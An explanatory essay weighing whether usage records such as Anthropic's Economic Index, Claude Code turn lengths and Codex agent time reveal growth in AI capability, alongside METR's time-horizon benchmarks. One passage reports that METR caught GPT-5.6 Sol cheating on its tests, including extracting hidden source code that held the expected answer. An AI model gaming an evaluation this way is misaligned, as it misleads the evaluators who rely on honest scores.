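# Rising complexity and autonomy of tasks delegated to AI, and what they show about capability

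## What usage records are and why they might reveal capability

AI companies keep records of how people use their systems, and since 2025 several have published summaries. The summaries cover what people ask for, how much of a job they hand over and how long the system works before a person steps in. The jobs have grown by several of these measures, which might be a sign that the AI got better.

A lasting rise in delegation to AI is some sign that the work comes back usable, because someone who hands over an afternoon's work and gets unusable results will probably not try it again. But people also delegate more as they get used to a tool, and would do so even if the underlying model never changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to the models.

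### Why look past benchmarks

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that every model attempts under the same conditions. Usage records lack that uniformity, but they attract interest partly because benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) describes the usual cycle: models learn to ace a test almost as soon as it appears (researchers call this saturation), someone writes a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones.

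METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a way round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It combined three sets of mostly software tasks and measured each task by how long it takes a person. The tasks range from single steps that take a developer a second to research problems that can take an expert a full working day.

METR first times people with the relevant expertise on the tasks, which gives each task a human time, t. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each. Success becomes rarer as t grows, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to that decline. The curve can be written as chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". A stricter threshold gives a shorter horizon.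 If k is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

To locate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. In January 2026 it released an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and said it expected to make more changes to keep up with growing capabilities (METR, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next month, and METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little was left to set an upper limit. In May METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was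 "at least 16 hours". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026), so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can greatly change an estimate in that range.

A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. Depending on that choice, the estimate for this model ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any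 of the values reliable.

Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the ceiling is partly an artefact of the 50% success threshold, which he considers a low bar anyway. At a threshold of 80% or 95%, he argues, the existing tasks leave plenty of room. He is right about this, since Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on the 80% version of the chart, well within the suite's range. However, a higher threshold does not address cheating.

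METR has since widened its tests. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did poorly on some of the open-ended tasks. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

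So harder tests are possible, and saturation alone would be a weak reason to turn to usage records. The stronger reason is that usage records come from real work, which is less tidy than benchmark tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every METR task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

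Some companies and commentators already treat usage records as evidence of capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeed at its researchers' own tasks, sorted by the time a person would need. Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks overstate what models can do. He finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure himself. Part of the gap between these figures and benchmark results may arise because METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers, while Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the particular field might work up to ten times faster. He thinks the gap is too large for this difference to explain fully.

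### What a usage record contains

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, to fix a failing test. The model opens a file, edits it, runs the test, gets an error, edits the file again, reruns the test and reports that it passes. An agent is a system that uses tools in a loop like this to pursue a goal. A tool call is one action in that loop, such as opening the file or running the test. A turn lasts from the programmer's message until the agent stops, whether because it has finished, it has a question or the programmer has interrupted it. If the programmer then asks for a similar fix elsewhere, a new turn begins, and the connected turns make up a session. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions.

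These terms are fairly standard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses turns and tool calls in this way. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data, also separates turns by human input and groups them into sessions.

How much a company can record depends on the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when each turn began and ended, whether the user had to approve each action, when the user interrupted, and how many earlier sessions that user had. Other firms build their own agents on Claude through a programming interface (an API). Anthropic cannot reliably link one API request to the next, so it analyses single tool calls, each with the instructions and conversation that led up to it. A sample of tool calls also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, because a job with 200 tool calls has 200 chances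 of entering the sample.

Researchers can use timestamps and counts without interpretation, but someone has to read the transcript to judge how hard a task was or how much the user left to the agent. Privacy rules keep researchers from reading customers' conversations, so they use a transcript classifier, which is a language model with a fixed set of questions. It reads each record, chooses a label for each question (or an option such as "not inferable"), and passes on the labels. The system then adds up the labels, groups similar cases, and drops groups that contain too few customers. Researchers receive a table of totals. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, its series on the economic uses of Claude, rates autonomy from 1 to 5 and sorts what each conversation produced into more than 30 types.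 Another Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

Some records also include an estimated human time, which is a guess at how long a skilled person would need for the task without AI. It has the same unit as METR's time horizon but a much weaker basis, because METR times people doing the tasks. Both differ from the length of a turn, which is elapsed time and depends on how fast the model runs.

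Classifiers make mistakes. When Anthropic checked by hand whether a person had taken part in a tool call, the classifier's "no" labels were nearly always correct, but its "yes" labels were sometimes wrong. A constant error of this kind does little to distort a trend, but an error that changes over time can create a false trend. This can happen when a company replaces the classifier with a newer model, or when transcripts grow longer and harder to judge. Sampling has also changed, from seven days of conversations for each of the earlier Economic Index reports to continuous sampling for the 2026 report.

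### From delegation to capability

People delegate a task to AI when they think the chance of a good result justifies the time spent describing the task and checking the work. A better model is more likely to succeed, and as users notice this, they delegate tasks they used to do themselves. This is the whole argument for inferring capability from usage. It is reasonable, but at least four other factors can also raise the measured complexity and autonomy of delegated tasks.

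As users gain experience with a model, they trust it more and describe tasks more clearly, so the same model succeeds more often. They also discover abilities it already had. Anthropic believes its models can handle considerably more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, delegation could keep rising for some time even if the model never changed.

Improvements to the product around a model can also increase autonomy. A harness that runs the tests by itself saves the user some checking, and a new default setting can remove a dozen requests for permission. Among conversations that ran on the same model, Sonnet, the Anthropic report found that autonomy was 0.26 points higher on the five-point scale in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. Marcus suspects that harnesses and other added tools also account for much of the recent progress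 on METR's chart. The distinction between model and harness improvements matters to anyone who wants to know how fast the models themselves are advancing.

The mix of users changes, which can shift the average even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose experienced users hand over 40% of their jobs whole and newcomers 10%. If experienced users go from supplying half of all jobs to three quarters, the overall share of jobs handed over whole rises from 25% to 32.5%. Statisticians call this a composition effect. An influx of cautious beginners could have the opposite effect and hide real growth among everyone else. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and says that its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

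The mix of tasks also changes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the same report, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Building a website leaves far more to the agent's judgement than translating a document, so usage records will show more autonomy in a month when people request more websites. Changes in the task mix are hard to separate from changes in capability, because people may be requesting websites precisely because the model has learned to build them. In that case, an analyst who holds the task mix fixed removes some of the effect of capability that she is trying to measure.

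Asking users does not resolve the question either. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users, people who delegated more also said that AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by delegating or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may have delegated more because they already believed it.

Delegation could rise even if a company froze its model for six months, because users would keep practising, engineers would keep improving the harness, and new customers would keep arriving. If delegation would have risen about as much with the same model, the rise is almost no evidence of better models. An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other, measures by how much. A frozen model could easily produce a general upward trend, so stronger evidence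 would be the same people, in an otherwise unchanged product, starting to delegate jobs they had always kept for themselves in the week a new model arrived. Even then, the increase would have to outlast the launch publicity, since people also try bigger jobs because they have read that the new model is better.

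## The share of work that people hand over whole

Since its first edition in February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked the share of use in which people hand Claude a complete task to do on its own. That share rose 12 percentage points in about eight months, which Anthropic thought might reflect better models, more trusting users, or both. It then fell seven points in three months, while the models kept improving.

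### Five kinds of conversation

The figures come from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. A transcript classifier assigns each conversation to one of five types:

- Directive: the user delegates a complete task with little back-and-forth, as in "translate this document".
- Feedback loop: Claude does the task and the user reports how it went, for instance by pasting in the error message that Claude's code produced.
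- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on something together, such as a cover letter that they redraft over several rounds.
- Learning: the user wants to understand something, such as how mortgage interest works.
- Validation: the user has already done the work, perhaps an essay, and wants Claude to check it.

Anthropic groups directive conversations and feedback loops as automation, and the other three types as augmentation.

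The border between the two groups is blurry. In its first report, Anthropic (2025) defined a feedback loop as task completion guided by "environmental feedback", which fits the error message well. In June 2026, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That could just as easily be task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The directive share avoids this problem, so it is the better series to follow.

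Even so, people don't necessarily hand over much work in a directive conversation. The classification is based on the form of the exchange, so a request to translate one paragraph counts as much as a request to build an app. It also doesn't account for what happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a full memo, which looks like automation, and then rewrites it herself, which is closer to augmentation.

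### The rise and the reversal

The first report drew on about a million conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. Automation made up 43% of them, consisting of directive conversations (27.8%) and feedback loops (14.8%). Augmentation made up the other 57%, consisting of task iteration (31.3%), learning (23.3%) and validation (2.8%).

Later editions give slightly lower figures for the same period, with automation at 41% and augmentation at 56%. These add up to 97%, presumably because the later editions include a few conversations in the total that fit none of the five types. The table uses the later figures so that its rows are comparable.

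| Conversations from | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The August figures come from Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, the first edition in which automation exceeded augmentation. They offered two main explanations for the rise in directive use. Better models may produce good work at the first attempt, so users need fewer follow-ups. Users may also have become more confident about delegating complete tasks, which Appel and colleagues call a form of learning-by-doing. If more capable models are taking over more tasks, the workers who do those tasks risk displacement, whereas if users are learning, the workers who adapt best can expect higher demand and wages. Appel and colleagues could not tell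 which explanation was right, and added that the user base might also have changed.

A shift in coding work seemed to support the capability explanation. The share of conversations about creating new code rose 4.5 percentage points, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If code works the first time, people have less to fix and more time to build things. But the categories are imprecise. Anthropic builds them from a US government list of occupational tasks, and 3.4 of the 4.5 points come from a single entry, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which also covers changes to old code. Two of the seven debugging entries became more common. The figures are consistent with models having become more reliable, but also with an influx of people who wanted to build small apps.

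The classifier had also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 for the spring conversations to Claude Sonnet 4 for the August ones. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly, so the new classifier did not create the trend. But automation was 41% in the first sample, so about half of its eight-point rise may be due to the change of classifier. They also found the shift towards directive use across a wide range of occupations, which makes a change in the mix of tasks an unlikely cause. A change in the mix of users could also explain the shift, since new users might delegate more in every occupation.

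*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), published in January, reported that augmentation was ahead again in November 2025, by 52% to 45%, and that directive use had fallen to 32%. Most of the increase in augmentation came from task iteration, and the change was broad, as the earlier rise had been. Anthropic suggested that features added between the two samples might have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. These included file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows.

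Anthropic still thinks that the underlying trend is towards automation and that the August spike made it look faster than it is. This is possible, since November's directive share was five points above the first sample's, but the evidence is weak. The series consists of a few short samples, and automation rose by only four points from the first sample to November. Two classifiers' estimates of automation in the same August conversations differed by at least that much.

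The following edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), covered one week in February 2026. It reported that augmentation had risen slightly again on Claude.ai, this time because of small increases in validation and learning. Automation also fell sharply in API traffic, which was more surprising because 77% of API use had been automation in August 2025.

The fall in API traffic may be weak evidence that businesses were delegating less. By February, coding work was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which made up a large share of the sampled API traffic. Software that sorts a company's invoices can run with nobody present, while a programmer using Claude Code may reply every few minutes. Claude Code also splits a job into many smaller API calls, so a job that a programmer hands over whole can appear in the data as many separately labelled pieces.

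In a separate rating of Claude.ai use, Anthropic found that users gave Claude slightly more autonomy between November and February, meaning that they left more of the decisions to it, even though another measure of delegation fell slightly. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a user may exchange many messages with Claude and still let it make most of the choices, or may send one message that leaves it nothing to decide.

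The June 2026 edition focused on other measures, such as what each conversation produced, but it did show how much delegation a series based on chat can miss. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update.

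### Why the reversal weakens the capability reading

The directive share fell seven points between August and November 2025, even though Anthropic notes that most of the November conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the August sample. Something other than model quality therefore lowered the share by at least seven points, and by more if the new model was raising it. The cause could have been new features, new users, a different season or a difference in labelling, and a similar change could have produced much of the 12-point rise earlier in the year.

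The trust explanation has the same problem. Individual users are unlikely to have lost confidence in Claude within three months, just as it was improving. An influx of cautious newcomers is also unlikely to have lowered the average, because Anthropic later found that newer users were more directive than long-standing ones. A comparison between countries counts against both explanations. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with heavy Claude use handed over complete tasks less often than people in countries with light use, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. If growing experience or trust drove directive use, people in the heavy-use countries should have done so more often. Model quality is not an obvious reason for the gap either, since both groups were using the same product in the same period.

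The models could still have been improving. A better model can raise the directive share, but it can also lower it, because people bring it harder jobs. Suppose someone has ten conversations with Claude in a week and hands over the whole task in four of them. With a new model, she hands over six of the ten. She also starts five ambitious projects she would never have tried with the old model, and works through each of them with Claude step by step. Six of her 15 conversations are now directive, so her directive share is still 40%, even though she is delegating more work and getting more out of the model.

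A rising directive share could mean that people are asking for easier things. A quick request for a sports result or a translation needs no follow-up, however good the model is. The share would therefore be a weak guide to capability even if it had risen without interruption.

### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

OpenAI's consumer data do not show a steady move towards delegation either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used a classifier to sort messages by what the user wanted. In "Asking" messages, users seek information or advice, such as which of two job offers to accept. In "Doing" messages, they request a piece of output, such as a drafted email or some code. In "Expressing" messages, they want neither, as when they remark on their day.

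In July 2024, asking and doing had about equal shares. By late June 2025, asking had risen to roughly 52% and doing had fallen to about 35%, with expressing making up the rest. Total use was growing quickly, so people were probably requesting more output in total, but requests for advice and information grew faster.

"Doing" and "directive" are different categories. If a user asks ChatGPT for a draft and revises it there over ten rounds, the messages may well count as doing, while Anthropic would call the conversation task iteration. Even so, the two series moved in different directions during the first half of 2025, the period they both cover, when both companies were releasing better models. If capability were the main influence on how people divide their requests, the two products would probably show some similarity. Differences in who uses them, and for what, seem to matter more. Part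 of the shift on ChatGPT probably comes from the growth of use outside work, where people have fewer documents to produce.

### The work that Claude leads inside Anthropic

The trend is much steeper among Anthropic's own staff. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

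"Leads" is a level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide how to address it, then develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

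Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to the training data makes a model worse at arithmetic. If she specifies each experiment, reads the results and tells Claude what to run next, Claude is collaborating. If she asks Claude the question and supervises while it designs the experiments, runs them and writes up the answer, Claude is leading.

*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August. With 26% at AL4, more than 64% was at AL3, so most of the work was still done under close human direction. The share at AL4 had risen from under 1% in February, which shows that Anthropic's way of working changed, but the models' abilities need not have grown in anything like the same proportion. If a lot of work was just below the AL4 threshold in February, a moderate improvement could have moved much of it to AL4 within a few months.

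The ratings should be treated with some caution because Anthropic's own models made them, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. For example, a model may credit Claude with a decision that two researchers had already made in an unrecorded conversation. Such errors would inflate the trend if staff document Claude's work more thoroughly as they use it more.

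The index and the Claude.ai series can diverge even if both are accurate. The index rates research tasks, so a week-long project can matter a lot, whereas the Claude.ai series counts conversations, most of which are much smaller. They also define delegation differently. A researcher who checks on Claude twenty times during a project may still be supervising work that Claude leads, but twenty replies in a chat window would probably count as task iteration.

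The settings have even less in common. Claude.ai's users change over time and use it for recipes and coursework as well as office work, while Anthropic has reorganised itself around agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff built tools to monitor the agents' work. Few people who use a chat product at home would build such tools in order to delegate more.

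The two series also cover different periods. Anthropic has described changes in the balance of automation and augmentation on Claude.ai only up to February 2026, when the index begins. Claude.ai users may have started to delegate much more since then, so the two trends do not contradict each other.

The index is probably better evidence of capability than the directive share, though it is still far from a pure measure of it. Anthropic's researchers already had every opportunity and a strong interest in handing work to Claude in February, yet Claude led almost none of their work. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore a less convincing explanation than it would be for the general public. But the company was changing its tools and workflows at the same time as its models, and the index cannot separate their effects. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their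 output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the tools around it.

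## How long agents work before a person steps in

Claude Code offers a more direct measure of delegation than chat, because Anthropic can time how long the agent works in each turn before it stops. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic reported that the longest turns had nearly doubled in about three months. The rise was steady, with no obvious jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic argued that better models could not be the only cause.

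### The longest turns in Claude Code

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat from the middle of January. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, so the growth came from a very small fraction of turns.

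Anthropic attributes the stable median to the rapid growth of its user base. New users give Claude less latitude, so their short turns may offset longer ones among experienced users. But the median would also stay stable if most requests were small. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' own use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Half of the requests needed two tool calls or fewer, while the top 1% needed 113 or more.

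Anthropic considers the longest turns the best guide to where autonomy is heading, because they come from the most ambitious uses. However, such an extreme percentile can move a lot when the mix of users changes. Suppose one turn in a thousand runs past 45 minutes, all of them from experienced users, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers who never run the agent that long double the total number of turns, only one turn in two thousand passes 45 minutes, and the percentile drops even though nobody has changed their habits.

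Something like this may have happened in early 2026. Anthropic says the Claude Code user base doubled between January and mid-February, and suggests this as one reason for the decline. It also suspects that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, hobby projects may also have inflated the early January peak.

In a smaller dataset, a few unusual runs can shift the 99.9th percentile. Zhu and colleagues logged roughly 39,000 requests, so the top 0.1% would be about 39 requests. Jellyfish Research, which collects Claude Code data from client firms, reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's. In a small sample of its longest runs, it found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that was repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes without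 producing any output.

### Steps and seconds

A turn's length is its number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. In each step, the model produces output, usually calls a tool, and waits for the result. The average request in the logs of Zhu and colleagues took 8.8 steps and 4.3 minutes, or about 29 seconds per step.

A rise in turn length from 25 to 45 minutes could mean that an agent does much more on its own or slightly less, depending on how fast it works. For example, an agent that takes 60 steps at 25 seconds each has a turn of 25 minutes. If a newer version takes 12.5 seconds per step, a 45-minute turn contains 216 steps, which is 3.6 times as many in a turn only 1.8 times as long. If the newer version takes 50 seconds per step, a 45-minute turn contains only 54 steps.

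Turns can get shorter with no change in autonomy. Anthropic notes that its Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version, so a turn with 45 minutes of continuous output would take 18 minutes. Subagents, which are extra agents that the main one starts to work on parts of a job in parallel, also shorten turns.

A faster model does not speed up a slow tool. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of all tool time. Adding a single 20-minute test run to the agent's 60 steps would lengthen its turn from 25 minutes to 45. The figures can also include time spent waiting for the user. In SyFI's online atlas of the same logs, a request's length includes the wait for tools but not the wait for the person's next message. Zhu and colleagues time Claude's tools from the call to the result, so if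 a command waits ten minutes for the user's approval, those minutes may count as the agent's working time.

Turn length also depends on why turns end. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and found that Claude asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model that became better at noticing its own uncertainty could therefore have shorter turns on hard tasks. Long turns can also be a sign of problems. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

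### Why 45 minutes and five hours are different quantities

Anthropic compares its figures with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the time of the comparison, so it might seem that people were using only a small part of what the model could do.

If Claude spends 20 minutes on a job that would take a programmer five hours, METR counts it as a five-hour task, while Anthropic records a 20-minute turn. METR's time horizon also depends on success, whereas Anthropic counts a turn's full length even if the result is useless. And a user may spread one job over several turns, so that no single turn reflects the size of the job.

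Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason from one to the other. Yet it concludes that together they suggest models can work with more autonomy than they are given, which it calls a deployment overhang. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because a fast enough model would show a large gap between the two numbers even if users gave it every job it could do. The overhang may still exist, but showing that would require other evidence.

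Jellyfish Research misreads METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months. It infers that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task. But METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so an agent could complete four-hour tasks without ever running for more than half an hour.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

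Counting an agent's actions instead of timing them removes the effect of its speed. Anthropic (2025) did this with 200,000 of its employees' Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of tool calls without human input in a transcript rose from 9.8 calls in February to 21.2 in August, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

These changes partly measure the same thing, because the agent works for longer stretches when a person interrupts the same work less often. If the amount of work had stayed the same and been spread evenly between human turns, the fall from 6.2 turns to 4.1 would have lengthened each stretch by about half. The longest run grew by 116%, so Claude was probably also doing more work per transcript.

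More actions can mean a bigger job or a less efficient agent. An agent that fixes a bug at the first attempt may need five tool calls, while one that tries several wrong fixes first may need 30. Anthropic later found that its staff intervened less while success on their hardest tasks rose, so wasted effort is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But some of the growth may come from a change in the work employees gave Claude Code, since by August many more transcripts were about building new features.

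Human turns are hard to count because software generates some of the messages that the model receives as user messages. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average of 7.8 such messages per Claude Code session, of which the harness generated 2.0, including system reminders and instructions for particular skills. In OpenClaw, another agent product, the harness generated 7.4 of the 10.7. If an analyst mistakes these messages for human ones, the agent will seem to need more supervision than it does, and the error will grow if the harness starts to send more of them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with users who have Claude Code start new sessions, because the model's opening message can look as if a person typed it. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user in that analysis found no obvious errors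 of this kind.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much broader group of users between October 2025 and April 2026. The typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, though sometimes to more than 100. The figure of 21.2 actions inside Anthropic was based on the longest run in each transcript, so the average of ten does not indicate a decline.

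Prompts led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point expertise scale, or about 40% from bottom to top. Much of the raw gap therefore reflects differences in what experts ask for and which models they use. The rest suggests that prompts can lead to more actions as users become more expert, even if the model stays the same.

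### Adding up parallel agents

OpenAI has published a different measure, the total time a person's agents work in a day. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the active time of all the Codex turns each user started on a given day. They included pauses of up to 30 minutes and dropped longer ones, which mostly occur when an agent is waiting for its user. Overlapping turns count separately, so the total can exceed 24 hours.

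On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee used 2.5 hours of agent time. Employees at the 99th percentile used about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That was up 88% since 7 April. Growth was slower outside the company.

| Codex users | Growth in daily agent time at the 99th percentile | Never ran two agents at once in the week before 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 88% | 10.7% |
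| Organisational accounts | about 25% | 67.4% |
| Individual accounts | about 50% | 63.9% |

Total agent time adds up the hours worked by all of a person's agents, so it doesn't measure task length. If eight agents each spend half an hour fixing a small bug, the total is four agent-hours, but no agent has worked alone for more than half an hour. The 71 hours could be three very long runs or 142 half-hour jobs. An 88% increase could come from longer jobs, more jobs at once, or people keeping agents busy overnight.

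At OpenAI, running several agents at once is clearly a large part of it. Nearly 29% of employees had five or more running at the same time at some point in that week. This is indirect evidence of capability, because a person couldn't manage five agents if each needed help every two minutes. But Johnston and colleagues point out that adoption depends on more than capability. The table shows that use differs even where the same model is available. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, and they share advice about working with agents.

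METR found a similar spread among seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. While at least one session was active, one person averaged 2.3 main agents, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. All seven were using Claude Code in the same month, so work habits and the type of work probably explain the difference better than the model. METR warns that the extra tasks people take on in parallel may be less valuable, which would make total agent time a poor measure of how much useful work people delegate.

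### Does a smooth rise rule out better models?

Anthropic argues that new models alone don't explain why the longest Claude Code turns grew. If turn length depended only on the model, it should jump around each release and stay flat until the next. Instead, the 99.9th percentile of turn length climbed steadily, as one would expect if experienced users were gradually trusting the tool more and taking on bigger projects while engineers kept improving the product.

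This is a good argument against the idea that everyone switches to a new model at once and immediately gives it longer jobs. But better models could also cause a gradual rise if people adopt them slowly. For example, if the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes with an old model and 45 with a new one, and a tenth of all use moves to the new model each week, the overall figure will climb for ten weeks. Slow uptake probably isn't the main explanation, though, because the people who run the longest turns are likely to be enthusiasts who try a new model in its first few days.

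The seven-day averaging in Anthropic's chart cannot explain much either, although it smooths sudden changes. A one-day jump of ten minutes would appear as a rise of about 1.4 minutes a day for a week, which would still look like a steep step on a chart covering several months.

Delayed trust is a more serious problem for the argument. A user may give a new model only familiar jobs for the first few weeks, then leave it alone for an hour only after she notices that it no longer needs correcting. The better model caused the longer turn, but the effect appears weeks after the release and at a different time for each user. If another model arrives before everyone has adjusted, the effects overlap and the line can look smooth. Anthropic lists growing trust as an alternative explanation to capability, but users may trust the model more because it has improved.

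A jump could also not show up in a chart of minutes. If a new model takes twice as many steps before it stops but each step takes half as long, turn length stays the same.

Jellyfish Research splits its 99.9th percentile of turn length by model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it started out lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90. Jellyfish Research concludes that the new model extended how long agents can run, but that users took time to discover this. The delay fits the idea that trust builds gradually, but 90 minutes is within the old model's range, so any lasting effect on turn length was small. The spike looks more like experimentation with a new release. The people who chose Opus 4.7 early may also have differed from those who stayed with Opus 4.6.

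It is also unclear how smooth Anthropic's own series was. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a rebound from the January dip when Opus 4.6 was released in February, which would be the kind of jump Anthropic said was missing. But Anthropic mentions only the decline, and it published its study on 18 February, so the rebound can cover at most two and a half weeks. That is very little time for a seven-day average of an extreme percentile.

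The decline is better evidence than the smooth rise that capability isn't the only influence on turn length. Claude did not become less capable in late January, yet the longest turns got shorter. The rise mainly shows that users did not respond to new models all at once. It doesn't show how much of the increase better models eventually caused.

A proper release-date test would follow the same users, with an unchanged harness, from several weeks before a release to several weeks after. The company would record which model handled each turn, count steps as well as minutes, and separate out time spent waiting for tools or permission. Ideally, it would give the new model to a random half of these users first. The other half would show how much turns would have lengthened anyway, and the difference between the groups would show how much the new model added, including any increase from users trusting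 it more.

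## How difficult and valuable the requested tasks are

An agent can run for 45 minutes on a trivial task, so OpenAI and Anthropic have also scored the tasks people request. Their scores rose between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, most steeply on Codex. Within five months, the share of sampled Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person a full working day rose from about one in 50 to one in four. This increase probably comes partly from OpenAI's counting method and partly from people requesting larger tasks.

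### Time, price and a five-point scale

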